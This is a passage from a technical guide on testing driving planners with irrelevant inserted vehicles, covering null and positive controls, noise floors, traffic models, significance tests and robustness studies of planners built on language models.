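The number of combinations grows quickly, so PlanFuzz automates the search. It generates objects at random, moves any that break the rules to the nearest permitted position, and builds new tests from the earlier tests that brought the planner closest to a wrong decision. It took 46 s on average to find a fault, compared with 165 s without the step that enforces the rules and 208 s when random sampling replaced the guided search.

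PlanFuzz uses the conditions in the planner's source code to measure how close a scene is to flipping the planner's decision. A neural network has no comparable conditions, but plan displacement could guide the search instead, since it usually grows before a decision flips. Such a search can show that a fault exists, but not how often it occurs in ordinary scenes, because the search deliberately looks for bad cases.

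### Controls

For each base scene, the tester needs at least five kinds of run:

1. the unchanged scene, several times
2. the unchanged scene with the vehicle list in a different order
3. the scene with a car outside the policy's input range
4. the scene with the distractor
5. the scene with the same car as a positive control, in a place where it should change the plan

The first three are null controls. Repeated runs measure random variation, and reordering the list measures sensitivity to order.

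The out-of-range car is mainly useful in closed loop. The policy never receives it as input, so if adding it changes the drive by more than repeated runs differ, the simulation caused the change. For example, if all simulated cars draw random numbers from one shared sequence, an extra car shifts the numbers the others get. F may then drive differently, and the ego may rightly respond to F. Giving each car its own sequence avoids this.

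The positive control should resemble the distractor as closely as possible. In the merge, the tester can have the ego yield to F and then enter the gap behind it. B is a distractor when it is 6 s behind F, but when it is 2 s behind, the ego should wait for B as well. A car directly in front of the ego would be a weaker control, because a policy may respond to cars ahead and ignore the ones behind. In the left turn, the tester can start with an ego that is free to go and add an oncoming car 2 s away. If the plan doesn't change in the positive control, a policy that doesn't react to the distractor hasn't shown good judgement.

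All runs have to start from the same internal state. Wan and colleagues saved the planner's internal variables for each starting scene and restored them before every test. A learned policy with memory needs the same reset, because otherwise the second run starts with information left over from the first.

Repeating only the runs that look like failures is not enough, because it misses reactions that happen not to appear in the first run. Yousefizadeh and colleagues ran each test once, repeated it twice if the violation exceeded a threshold, and took the median. This removes some false alarms and saves time, since each test takes about two minutes.

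### Checking the added car

Before running the policy, the tester should check that the added car is physically plausible. It should be in a lane, face the right way and keep a normal distance from its neighbours. Yousefizadeh and colleagues found that CARLA stops immediately if objects overlap.

The inserted car also needs past positions that match its speed and heading, because many policies receive about a second of each vehicle's recent motion. If the car appears in the middle of a run, the policy could react to its sudden arrival rather than to its presence. Adding the car at the start of the run, before the policy makes its first plan, avoids this.

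Comparing tests with recorded traffic helps keep them realistic, but only if the tester compares the edited scene. Yousefizadeh and colleagues penalized tests that were too far from a set of about 800 scenes recorded while InterFuser drove in CARLA. They measured the distance from either the original scene or the edited one, whichever was closer to the recorded set, so an odd edit to an ordinary scene can escape the penalty.

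The added car must not hide any relevant vehicle from the ego. For a camera-based policy, the tester can draw straight lines from each camera to the edges of every relevant vehicle and reject the scene if the added car blocks any of these lines. An object-level planner needs the same check if its software leaves out vehicles that the ego could not see.

Finally, the tester should compare the policy's actual input with and without the added car, and confirm that the only difference is one new entry. A less obvious kind of displacement could occur in the system that Qu and colleagues built, which predicts the behaviour of at most eight nearby vehicles. In one experiment on dense motorway recordings, with a median of 67 vehicles within 100 m, it assumed that all the others would keep their speed. If an added car took F's place among the eight, F would remain in the scene, but the system would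 no longer predict that F would brake for the ego.

### Choosing how the other traffic behaves

A closed-loop insertion test needs a traffic model to move the other cars, and the choice of model affects what the test can detect. An open-loop test doesn't need a traffic model.

The simplest option is to replay the recording. F and L then drive identically with and without B, so they cannot pass on any effect of B. But they don't respond to the ego either, so F may drive into it if it merges earlier than the human driver did. L also cannot respond to an added car A ahead of it. A policy that slows down because it expects L to brake for A would therefore look wrong, even if its expectation was reasonable. For this reason, the condition in the table still has to hold.

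Rule-based traffic responds to the ego only in a limited way. nuPlan's standard reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so F ignores B, which suits a distractor test. But F also ignores an ego on the ramp until the ego enters F's lane. Of the 51 scenes that Hallgarten and colleagues examined, four had collisions during merges for this reason. For interPlan, they added assertive cars, which respond only once the ego has fully merged, and scenes with both kinds of car.

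Hagedorn and colleagues replaced the rule-based cars with cars controlled by SMART, a network trained on recorded traffic. Over eight seconds, SMART's cars deviated from the recorded paths by an average of 0.75 m, compared with 9.6 m for the rule-based cars. SMART's cars also respond to traffic in neighbouring lanes, which matters in a merge.

Changing the traffic model changed the scores considerably. On ordinary scenes, nearly all planners lost 2 to 8 points out of 100. In dense lane changes, the planner CaRL fell from 66 to 29, while Diffusion Planner rose from 16 to 27. Even the recorded human drive scored 94 with replayed traffic, 80 with rule-based cars and 76 with learned ones. The two runs of an insertion test therefore need to use the same traffic model, and results from different models are not directly comparable.

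Simulated cars driven by a learned model may themselves react to an irrelevant vehicle. SMART, for example, also learned by imitation and takes all nearby vehicles as input. If F slows down because the tester added B, the ego may be right to change its plan. To check for this, the tester can drive the ego along a fixed path, with and without B, and compare how F and L move. If they move differently, B is relevant in that simulator, even if its position meets the condition in the table.

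In their nuPlan tests, Hagedorn and colleagues made SMART always choose the most probable movement, which removes randomness and makes paired runs easier to compare. The added car is better controlled by a fixed script, because a distractor controlled by SMART could become relevant. In one of their scenes, a SMART car turned right and then stopped at the side of the road, where the ego had to steer around it.

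Qu and colleagues combined replay with rules. Each car follows its recording until the ego, or a car that is already reacting, is directly ahead and too close, after which the Intelligent Driver Model controls it. On average, 97% of the other cars were still following their recordings at any given decision. This is a good starting point for a merge test because most of the traffic is identical in both runs and F can still brake for an ego that has moved in front of it. F will not make room before the ego moves in, so a second series with learned traffic is worthwhile if the first one finds a reaction.

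### Adding cars to camera images

If a policy takes camera images, the added car has to appear in them. The CARLA simulator draws the car, so the tester controls its exact position and speed. Recorded images are harder to edit.

*AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) edits recorded driving images automatically. One network marks the region of the image that may change, and an image generator paints the new object there, accounting for lighting and shadows. A video generator then produces a short clip from the edited image and the car's recorded motion, so the object looks consistent from frame to frame.

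They concede that the results may not be perfectly realistic, but argue that a driving system's failure to slow down for an added object is still a valid safety concern. That argument works for relations that expect slowing, such as their example of adding a red light before an intersection. It doesn't work for a distractor test, where the plan should stay the same, because a blurred edge or a wrong shadow can cause a change that looks like a reaction to the added car.

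The video step generates the whole clip anew, so the road and the other cars may also differ from the recording. It also determines how the added car moves, so the car may not keep the speed or distance that made it irrelevant. A reconstructed scene, as in HUGSIM, gives the tester more control over the car's position and can show the same car consistently in all the cameras, but the images can still contain flaws around it.

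Rendered insertions therefore need their own null controls. The tester can pass the unedited image through the same video generator and compare the policy's plan with its plan from the original recording. The tester can also repaint the marked region with empty road instead of a car. If the plan changes as much with the repainted road as with the added car, the tester cannot attribute the change to the car.

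## How to measure the change and separate it from noise

An insertion test produces two plans, or two drives, that are rarely identical. The tester has to choose which differences to measure, then check whether they exceed the noise floor, which is how much the plan varies under null controls.

### Four measures

As a formula, plan displacement is

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t^{+} - p_t^{0}\rVert$$

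Here p⁺ and p⁰ are the planned positions with and without the added vehicle. The measure has no sign, so a plan that ends 2 m short gets the same value as one that runs 2 m too far. It also depends on which points the tester compares. For example, if a distractor makes *PlanT 2.0* brake without changing its path, its timed waypoints move but its path points do not.

The sign of the change in planned speed, Δv = v⁺ − v⁰, distinguishes needless braking from needless acceleration. Δv does not capture swerves, and if the tester reads the speed at a single moment, it also misses braking that starts later in the plan.

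Decision flips need a separate count for each direction. Let N_my be the number of scenes in which the distractor changes merging ahead into yielding, and N_ym the number in which it does the reverse. Over n scenes,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{N_{my} + N_{ym}}{n}, \qquad \text{net shift} = \frac{N_{my} - N_{ym}}{n}$$

With 40 flips each way in 1,000 scenes, the flip rate is 8% but the net shift is zero. The policy has become less predictable without becoming more cautious. The flip rate also leaves out reactions too small to change the decision.

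None of these three measures shows whether the new plan is more dangerous. For that, the tester can compare the lowest time to collision in each run:

$$\Delta TTC_{min} = \min_t TTC^{+}(t) - \min_t TTC^{0}(t)$$

In the merge example, the time to collision with F is 6 s. If a distractor makes the ego drive at 18 m/s instead of 20 m/s, that time falls to 4.3 s. A needless reaction that looks cautious can therefore shorten the time to a rear-end collision.

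When two cars have nearly the same speed, a small speed change can greatly alter the time to collision (TTC). With F 30 m behind at 20.5 m/s and the ego at 20 m/s, TTC is 60 s. Slowing the ego by 0.5 m/s halves it to 30 s, though neither value is a cause for concern. TTC is also undefined if the cars are not on a collision course, as *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) points out. Comparing 1/TTC avoids both problems, because it stays near zero when a collision is far off and the tester can set it to zero when there is no collision course.

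*PRISA* (2026) describes post-encroachment time as the better measure for crossing paths, as in the left turn. This is the time between one road user leaving the shared area and the other arriving there. If the ego clears the oncoming lane after 5 s and the oncoming car arrives after 7 s, the value is 2 s. A distractor that makes the ego hesitate for 1.5 s cuts it to 0.5 s. According to *HERMES* (2026), small changes in position can alter both time measures substantially, so these measures need a noise floor too.

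### The noise floor of *PlanT 2.0*

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured how much the order of the object list affects the plans of *PlanT 2.0*. In 99% of cases, reordering changed the planned speed by no more than 2.0 m/s and the path by no more than 1.5 m. They use these values as the noise floor and divide each reaction by them:

$$R = \max\left(\frac{|\Delta v|}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{D_{path}}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

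Only an R above 1 counts as a reaction. If adding B slows the plan by 1.4 m/s and moves the path by 0.3 m, R is 0.7. Reordering the list could have caused a change this large, so the result doesn't show that the policy reacted to B.

The floor for speed may be so high because the planner derives speed from the third and fourth waypoints, which are a quarter of a second apart. If it divides the distance between them by 0.25 s, moving one waypoint by half a metre changes the speed by 2 m/s.

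A single value above the floor can still be noise. By definition, 1% of reorderings exceed each limit, so 1–2% exceed at least one. In 1,000 scenes, a tester should expect 10 to 20 apparent reactions from reordering alone.

Averaging can reveal reactions far below the floor. If the order effects follow a normal distribution around zero, a 99th percentile of 2.0 m/s implies a standard deviation of about 0.78 m/s. Averaging over 1,000 independent scenes reduces the standard error to about 0.025 m/s, so an average slowdown of 0.2 m/s would be easy to detect. The tester has to average signed changes, because the order effects don't cancel out in absolute values. For a single scene, the tester can shuffle the list 20 times with the distractor and 20 times without, then compare the two averages, which gives a standard error of about 0.17 m/s.

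These noise values apply to one planner in scenes from two CARLA towns, so a tester has to measure them again for any other planner or set of scenes. The null control should also disturb the object list in a similar way to the insertion. A full shuffle moves nearly every object in the list, whereas adding a car at the end moves none, so a noise floor from full shuffles could hide a real reaction to the added car.

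Some planners use no random numbers and are unaffected by the order of vehicles in the input. Their open-loop noise floor is practically zero, so any change in the plan is a real reaction, and the tester only has to decide whether it is large enough to matter.

### Random seeds and simulators

Policies that start from random noise need a null control for the random seed as well. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, compare two plans only if they come from the same scene and the same seed. They edit the explanations that driving models write, and subtract the displacement that results from rewording an explanation without changing its meaning. The same subtraction works for a distractor in scene i:

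$$E_i = D_i^{\text{distractor}} - D_i^{\text{null}}$$

The excess displacement is the average of E over all scenes. To help judge how large their results were, Manalu and colleagues also blanked the cameras, which moved the plans by 2.4–3.3 m on average. A distractor test can use its positive control for the same comparison.

*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) shows how much the seed can change results, though its planners do not drive cars. On one task, an unmodified planner's success rate ranged from 58% to 84% across seeds. The largest effect of any modification in the study was 4.9 percentage points. Comparing runs with matching seeds was precise enough to detect one effect.

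Fixing the seed does not help in closed-loop tests if the simulator varies between runs. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*) ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the same driving system. In 43.6% of the scenarios, the count of at least one type of violation differed between runs. The counts varied most for driving too slowly and colliding with other vehicles, the outcomes that matter in a merge test. Only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied in another simulator, MetaDrive, with a different driving system.

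If the ego collides in 30% of identical runs of a merge, one run with a distractor and one without will have different outcomes 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), even if the distractor has no effect. A closed-loop test in CARLA therefore needs many runs with and without the distractor. Osikowicz and colleagues found that runs began to differ within the first three observations in 217 of the 220 scenarios, so they attribute the differences mainly to how the simulator sets up a scene.

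Testing the planner alone removes most of this noise. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the planning modules of Apollo and Autoware always give the same output for the same input. In the complete system, however, the modules run at slightly different times in each run, so the planner receives different inputs. Of 6,158 repeated Apollo scenarios, 187 had varying collision outcomes. The paper's tool records the messages exchanged during a drive, reconstructs the planner's inputs and replays them to the planner alone. A tester could add a distractor to each of these inputs and compare the plans step by step. This would be an open-loop test, because the inputs would still come from the recorded drive whatever the planner decided.

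The insertion software can introduce noise. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) tests robot policies by changing something in the middle of a task, and its null control replays the run without changing anything. Only one of 478 null runs had a different outcome from the original, but some diverged slightly because the simulator recalculates contacts after every edit, even an empty one. The null run of a distractor test should therefore also use the insertion software, but without inserting a car.

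### A worked example with 1,000 merges

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 independent merge scenes three times: unchanged, with a distractor, and with a null control such as a reordered list. The distractor flips 80 decisions and the null control flips 30. Both flip the decision in 15 scenes.

| | Null control flips the decision | Null control does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor flips the decision | 15 | 65 | 80 |
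| Distractor does not | 15 | 905 | 920 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The raw flip rate of 8% overstates the effect of the distractor, because 3% of decisions flip without one. The excess is 5 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether such an excess could be chance. It ignores the scenes in which the distractor and the null control have the same result and uses only the 80 in which they differ. If the distractor had no effect of its own, these should split about evenly, but the split is 65 to 15:

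$$\chi^2 = \frac{(65 - 15)^2}{65 + 15} = \frac{2500}{80} = 31.25$$

Chance produces a value above 3.84 5% of the time, and a value as high as 31.25 less than once in ten million. The 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from about 3.3 to 6.7 percentage points. If only a few scenes differ, the tester should use the exact binomial version of the test.

The total can hide a difference between directions. Suppose 60 of the distractor's flips go from merging to yielding and 20 go the other way, while the null control has 15 flips in each direction. The excess is then 4.5 points towards yielding and 0.5 points towards merging. The excess towards merging is too small to distinguish from noise, although flips in that direction are more likely to cause a crash.

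If a tester finds no dangerous flips in 1,000 independent scenes, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or one in every 330 or so merges. At a true rate of p, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 scenes without a dangerous flip.

The upper limit assumes that the scenes are independent. If the 1,000 scenes are ten nearly identical frames from each of 100 merges, they carry little more information than 100 scenes, and the limit rises to about 3%. Testing many types of distractor can instead cause false alarms. With 20 types and a 5% significance level, one will look harmful by chance on average, even if the policy ignores them all.

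### A stability test that a repair can pass automatically

The audit by Guo and colleagues uses separate indices for needless and necessary reactions. Its Causal Stability Index is based on the average change in the plan after an edit that should not matter:

$$CSI = 1 - E[d(a, a')]$$

Here a and a′ are the plans before and after the edit, and d is a normalised distance between them. A planner that never reacts scores 1. The Causal Response Index is the share of scenes in which the plan moves in the correct direction after a relevant edit, such as making the lead car brake. A third index measures stability under style changes, such as from day to night.

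The audit looks for road users that influence the plan without a physical reason. It deletes each one, measures how far the plan moves, and divides this by the largest movement in the frame. The result is an influence Ĩ between 0 and 1, which the audit combines with the physics score ρ described earlier:

$$PCR = \tilde{I}\,(1 - \rho)\,(1 + \lambda\sigma)$$

σ measures how much the influence varies between conditions such as rain and night, and λ sets its weight. The audit flags road users whose PCR exceeds a threshold. The repair, test-time causal masking, deletes the flagged road users from the planner's input and reruns the planner without retraining it.

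Dividing by the largest movement gives one road user an influence of 1 even in a frame where no deletion moves the plan by more than a few millimetres. The formula has no noise floor, so a flagged influence is large compared with others in the frame but may still be negligible for driving.

Guo and colleagues show that a repair that has already masked every road user with a low ρ can't be checked by deleting those road users and seeing whether the plan changes. The plans before and after deletion are identical, so the stability score is exactly 1.00 whether or not ρ identifies the right road users. They therefore added an insertion probe, which places a new object to the side of the ego's corridor, runs the audit and repair on both versions of the scene, and compares the plans.

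The table gives results for their artificial planner.

| Repair | Stability, deleting low-ρ objects | Stability, insertion probe | Response | Share of objects masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Mask all objects with a low ρ | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Mask the most influential objects | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 38% |
| Mask objects with a high PCR | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 13% |

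The last two repairs are equally stable in the insertion probe, but masking the most influential objects eliminates most of the planner's correct responses. Masking everything with a low ρ gives the best stability by removing two-thirds of the scene, most of which the planner already ignored.

A distractor test can be circular in the same way. Suppose an engineer filters out all cars more than 5 s behind F, and the tester then adds car B 6 s behind F. The plan cannot change, so the result does not show whether 5 s is a safe limit. The tester has to choose positions by a criterion independent of the filter and include some where B should affect the plan.

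The rise from 0.82 to 0.97 in the insertion probe is weak evidence about trained planners, because the researchers built the flaw into the artificial planner. That planner hardly reacts to roadside objects other than mailboxes and billboards, and the audit flagged 80% of the inserted objects as influential, so most of the inserted objects were probably mailboxes or billboards.

Guo and colleagues also applied the repair to SparseDrive, which depends mainly on relevant road users but occasionally reacts strongly to an irrelevant one. The recorded frames have no labels identifying irrelevant road users, so the researchers had to use the deletion check based on ρ, which they treat as an upper bound. Even on this measure, masking raised stability only from 0.887 to 0.896.

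Masking also increased the plan's average distance to the recorded human path from 0.89 to 0.96 m. Because the change was under 0.1 m, the researchers conclude that this common error score cannot detect whether a planner depends on irrelevant road users. The conclusion is plausible, but the result supports it only weakly, because masking moved the plans only slightly and the average distance to a fixed path can never change by more than the plan itself moves. A large displacement that left the error unchanged would be much better evidence.

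### Removing a pedestrian and changing the light

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six trained camera-based policies on recorded frames edited in two ways. The relevant edit removed a pedestrian near the ego's path and filled in the background, and the irrelevant edit darkened the image to resemble night. For each policy, they divided the average plan displacement from removing the pedestrian by the average displacement from darkening the image. A policy that responds to the pedestrian and ignores the light should have a ratio well above 1, but all six ratios were below 1.

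| Policy | Pedestrian effect ÷ light effect | Specificity | Hazard sensitivity | Planned distance ÷ human's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| LTF | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| SimLingo | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 2.19 |
| AutoVLA | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1.13 |

The last three policies use language models. SimLingo trained only in CARLA, so real images were unfamiliar to it.

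The low ratios do not mean that the reactions to pedestrians are noise. The darkening was strong, and a milder version would probably have raised the ratios. The darkening also made some pedestrians harder to detect. An independent detector found the pedestrian in every original image but in only 90% of the darkened ones. When Yang and colleagues kept only the edits that the detector had verified, the ratios rose to 0.30–0.64.

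A better null control for removing a pedestrian is to fill in a patch of road where nobody was standing. The researchers also did this, and editing the empty road moved the plans only 5–17% as far as removing a pedestrian did. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) hides road users in camera images and, as a similar control, also hides random areas of the same size.

The reaction to darkness is itself a problem because the models planned to drive faster in the darkened images (DiffusionDrive by 37%, SimLingo by 16% and LTF by 12%) and to pass closer to the pedestrian.

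Specificity is the closest of these measures to a distractor test, although it involves pedestrians and deletion. It uses only frames in which the pedestrian required no reaction:

$$SP = e^{-D/0.5\ \text{m}}$$

A displacement of 0.14 m gives a score of 0.76, and 0.41 m gives 0.44. SimLingo had the lowest score, but it also planned to travel more than twice as far as the human drove. The same percentage change in speed produces a larger displacement in a longer plan, so some of the difference between policies may come from plan length.

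Hazard sensitivity measures how much safer the plan is when the pedestrian is visible, on a scale from −1 to 1. It uses frames in which the plan made without the pedestrian would come within 1 m of the pedestrian. The recorded human drives scored 0.57 and no policy scored above 0.10. Alpamayo-1.5 had the best specificity but almost no hazard sensitivity, so its plans may stay steady around harmless pedestrians only because it responds weakly to all pedestrians.

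The direction of the changes supports that concern. In a second set of 246 scenes, Yang and colleagues found 121 cases in which the pedestrian clearly moved a policy's plan. The plan gave the pedestrian more room in 43 of them and less in 42. A measure of plan displacement alone would have classed all 121 as reactions to a hazard. They also repeated these scenes at higher starting speeds and found 787 cases in which the plan made without seeing the pedestrian came within 1 m of that person. Seeing the pedestrian led to genuine avoidance in only 15 of these (1.9%).

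Collisions in the first set of frames show the same pattern. For SimLingo, seeing the pedestrian prevented 21 collisions and caused 30. The difference between the number prevented and the number caused was not significant for any policy in an exact binomial test.

All these tests are open-loop, so a policy might still avoid the pedestrian in a later plan. The values also depend on the city. Between frames from Boston and Singapore, the policies kept roughly the same order of specificity (a rank correlation of 0.60), but only 60% of their individual scores stayed within their Boston confidence intervals. A tester who moves to a new city should therefore remeasure the reactions and the noise floor.

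Forty frames were enough to rank the six policies stably by specificity. Establishing whether a policy responds to hazards at all took more, from 57 to an estimated 1,326 frames for five of the six policies, because few recorded frames call for a reaction. An insertion test can avoid this shortage by creating frames that do call for one, as positive controls.

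## Planners built on language models

A tester can add a car to a text-based planner's input by writing just one more line. This is easier than adding a car for any other type of planner, but the result is harder to interpret because a language model can change its decision for reasons unrelated to the car. Vision-language-action models can answer questions about a car and explain their plans, so a tester may be tempted to rely on those answers and explanations instead of measuring the plan.

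### From a car to a line of text

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, tested language models as drivers on a simulated motorway. An added car would pass through these steps:

1. A program selects the five cars closest to the ego.
2. A template turns each car into a sentence with its lane, position, speed and acceleration, and states whether it is ahead of or behind the ego.
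3. The program searches a collection of earlier scenes for the three with the most similar descriptions. It adds them to the prompt as worked examples, each with the decision for that scene.
4. The program adds a preferred driving style and a list of available actions.
5. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with the number of one action.
6. The program extracts that number. If it finds no valid number, it asks the model again.

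The added car can change the prompt in several ways before the model runs. In the paper's sample scene, the ego is in the third of four lanes, and the fifth-closest car is 42 m behind it in the same lane. If a tester adds a car 30 m away in the leftmost lane, the program drops the car 42 m behind the ego from the description. The new description may also resemble different earlier scenes, in which case the model receives different worked examples.

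The following prompts are an invented example for the merge. Without B, the prompt is:

> You are on a ramp and must join the main road. To merge, you need a gap of at least 4 s between two cars. Every car, including yours, drives at 25 m/s. Car L is 30 m ahead of you. Car F is 5 m behind you. Reply with the name of the car you will merge directly behind.

With B, it is:

> You are on a ramp and must join the main road. To merge, you need a gap of at least 4 s between two cars. Every car, including yours, drives at 25 m/s. Car L is 30 m ahead of you. Car F is 5 m behind you. Car B is 155 m behind you. Reply with the name of the car you will merge directly behind.

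The gap between L and F is 35 m, or 1.4 s, so the ego has to let F pass and the correct reply is "F". B is 150 m, or 6 s, behind F. That leaves enough room, so the correct reply is still "F", but the model now has to subtract and divide to establish this.

Suppose the model's output for the second prompt is "B", with the explanation that traffic is approaching from behind. F is behind the ego in both prompts, so the explanation would fit the first equally well, and the tester cannot yet tell whether B caused the change.

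The tester can create a positive control by changing only 155 m to 55 m, which shrinks the gap behind F to 2 s and makes "B" the correct reply. The number and order of the cars stay the same, and the prompt's length barely changes.

### Separating the car from other changes

Each of the other possible causes needs its own control.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Random sampling of words | Repeat each prompt many times and compare how often each reply occurs |
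| Order of the cars | Shuffle the cars without adding B, then try B's line in every position |
| Length of the prompt | Replace B's line with an equally long sentence that has no bearing on driving |
| Selection of cars | Save the final prompt and check that B's line is the only difference |
| Worked examples | Keep the examples from the scene without B |
| Extraction of the action | Count replies without a valid action separately |

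Sampling matters most because it affects every other comparison. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable word, which makes runs nearly repeatable but can hide a reaction. If B raises the probability of the reply "B" from 10% to 45% and "F" accounts for the rest, the reply at temperature zero is "F" with or without B. At a temperature of 1, a hundred runs of each prompt would give about 10 "B" replies without B and about 45 with it.

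The tester could control for length with a sentence such as "The road was resurfaced in 2019." If this changes the replies as much as B's line does, extra text alone is enough to explain the reaction.

### How much decisions vary without an added car

No published study appears to add an irrelevant car to a language-model planner's prompt and measure how the planner's decisions change. The closest experiments alter the descriptions of cars already in the prompt, or the instructions around them. These experiments used models that have since been replaced by newer ones, so the rates below do not describe current models.

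Chakraborty and colleagues recorded motorway drives by a conventional planner and had four open models choose an action at each moment. They altered the prompts and measured how often the chosen action changed, which they call the inconsistency rate. In some prompts, they added small random errors, with a standard deviation of 0.2, to the measurements. In others, they left out a type of measurement, such as speed, or put the cars and the details about each car in random order.

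Shuffling had "a drastic impact on the inconsistency rate", with or without measurement errors. DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (8 billion) were more consistent than Dolphin 3.0 (8 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). Worked examples made Llama more consistent.

Shuffling is a null control. A driver needs to know the cars' speeds and may reasonably act differently without them, so leaving out every car's speed is not a null control.

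The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some decisions would have changed even between runs of the same prompt. In one scene, five runs of Llama on an identical prompt produced three different actions, but when the researchers shuffled the details before each run, all five produced the same action, slowing down. With only one run of each prompt, shuffling could have looked either harmful or harmless.

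The researchers also searched among the 240 possible combinations of edits in 20 scenes, sampling five replies for each combination they tried. Llama gave at least three different actions in about 60% of the combinations, Dolphin in 52% and Qwen in 24%. These figures measure how varied the replies were, not how many were wrong. Many of the combinations also removed useful information.

A tester could add "insert an irrelevant car" to the nine edits the search already uses. Covering every combination in 20 scenes takes 24,000 replies, which the researchers estimate would cost about $100. Searches covering only a quarter of the combinations found similar shares of varied replies.

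Instructions that do not mention any particular car may matter too. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) had OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drive two cars towards a merge point. The cars could only speed up or slow down, and neither had the right of way. Each car had its own copy of the model, which received a new description every second and returned a plan for the next four seconds. The researchers ran 11 starting situations ten times per model and compared the results with earlier data from human drivers.

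| Driver | Collisions | Average gap at the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.8% | 3.85 m |
| o3 | 0% | 9.28 m |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.5% | 3.84 m |

The researchers then removed one part of the prompt at a time. Gemini's collision rate was 38% without the record of the cars' recent motion and 15% without the instruction to drive like a human. With the planned 55 trials per version, neither rate differs clearly from the original 25%, but the rates vary enough between versions to mask a moderate effect of an added car.

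This study included no third car, so it does not test distractors. Its setup would suit such a test, but only with many more runs. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in collisions from 25% to 35% would require about 330 runs with the third car and 330 without it.

Rewording the navigation instruction is another useful null control. Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) did this in *ICR-Drive* for LMDrive and BEVDriver, two planners that combine sensor data with written directions. They tried eight rewordings per route, keeping the CARLA route and random seed fixed. CARLA's driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions.

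On short routes, rewording that preserved the meaning lowered LMDrive's score from 70 to 55 and BEVDriver's from 70 to 61. On longer routes, it raised LMDrive's score from 36 to 41 and lowered BEVDriver's from 49 to 43. Typing errors and changes in letter case raised LMDrive's score on the longer routes to 45.

Bad spelling is unlikely to improve driving, and at least part of the change is more likely due to variation between CARLA runs, which Osikowicz and colleagues found even when the setup was identical. A rewording control therefore also needs repeated runs with the original wording.

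### Which details flip a decision

A tester can search for the smallest edit that changes a decision, rather than trying edits at random. *DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) does this for LC-LLM, a planner that receives a text description of motorway traffic and chooses whether to change lanes. The method represents the description's words as vectors and calculates which changes to them would make a chosen decision more probable. A language model then rewrites the description, guided by the altered vectors and the original text. After 15 rounds, the method keeps the version closest to the original among those that change the decision.

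The researchers chose scenes in which the planner picked a safe manoeuvre but the recorded driver's manoeuvre would lead to a collision within four seconds if everyone kept their speed. They looked for edits to the scene description that would make the planner choose the recorded manoeuvre instead. An edit succeeded if it flipped the decision, kept the description's fixed wording and scored at least 0.95 for textual similarity.

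| Language model in the planner | Successful edits | Successful edits that led to a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 61% | 56% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 69% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 34% | 22% |

In one case, the method changed the ego vehicle's speed and lowered another vehicle's speed from 98.21 to 93.21 km/h, and the planner chose a manoeuvre that led to a collision.

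A small edit to the text can greatly change the driving situation. More than half of the edits that flipped the Llama planner from staying in its lane to a dangerous move to the right changed the ego vehicle's sideways speed. In the 19 cases closest to the original text, the original sideways speeds were at most 0.43 m/s to the right, and the edited speeds were as high as 4 m/s. A car moving sideways at 4 m/s crosses a typical lane in about a second. The planner should still have avoided the collision, but changing its plan was a reasonable response to such a large change in motion.

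Flaws that the researchers created on purpose provide more relevant evidence for distractor tests. They trained one planner on data in which the last digit of other vehicles' speeds predicted the correct manoeuvre. It performed about as well as a normal planner on data with the same pattern, but was much less safe on data without it. When the researchers searched for edits that flipped its decisions, the edits changed 53% of the meaningless digits, compared with 5% of the other editable words and numbers. A text planner can therefore learn to use a detail that is irrelevant to driving, and ordinary test data may not reveal it.

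*DRIV-EX* cannot add a car, because the edited text has to stay the same length. A tester could start from a description that already includes B and let the method edit only B's line, within values that keep B irrelevant. If a speed or distance within that range changes the decision, the planner depends on B. The method needs access to the network's internals, so it does not work on models available only as an online service.

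Such searches also need a check that the planner uses relevant details properly. In the human merging data, a car with a larger projected lead at the merge point was more likely to go first. For the same projected lead, the faster car was less likely to go first. Mohammad and colleagues found that o3 and Gemini both responded to the projected lead, but speed had no clear effect on o3's decisions and the opposite effect on Gemini's. For these two models, a positive control that changes only F's speed could show no effect or the opposite of the expected one, so changing F's distance would be more reliable.

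### Irrelevant details in other tasks

Outside driving, researchers have tested language models with irrelevant details for several years. GSM-IC, a 2023 test, added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and the models of the time solved fewer of them. Its design closely matches an insertion test because the added sentence doesn't change the correct answer.

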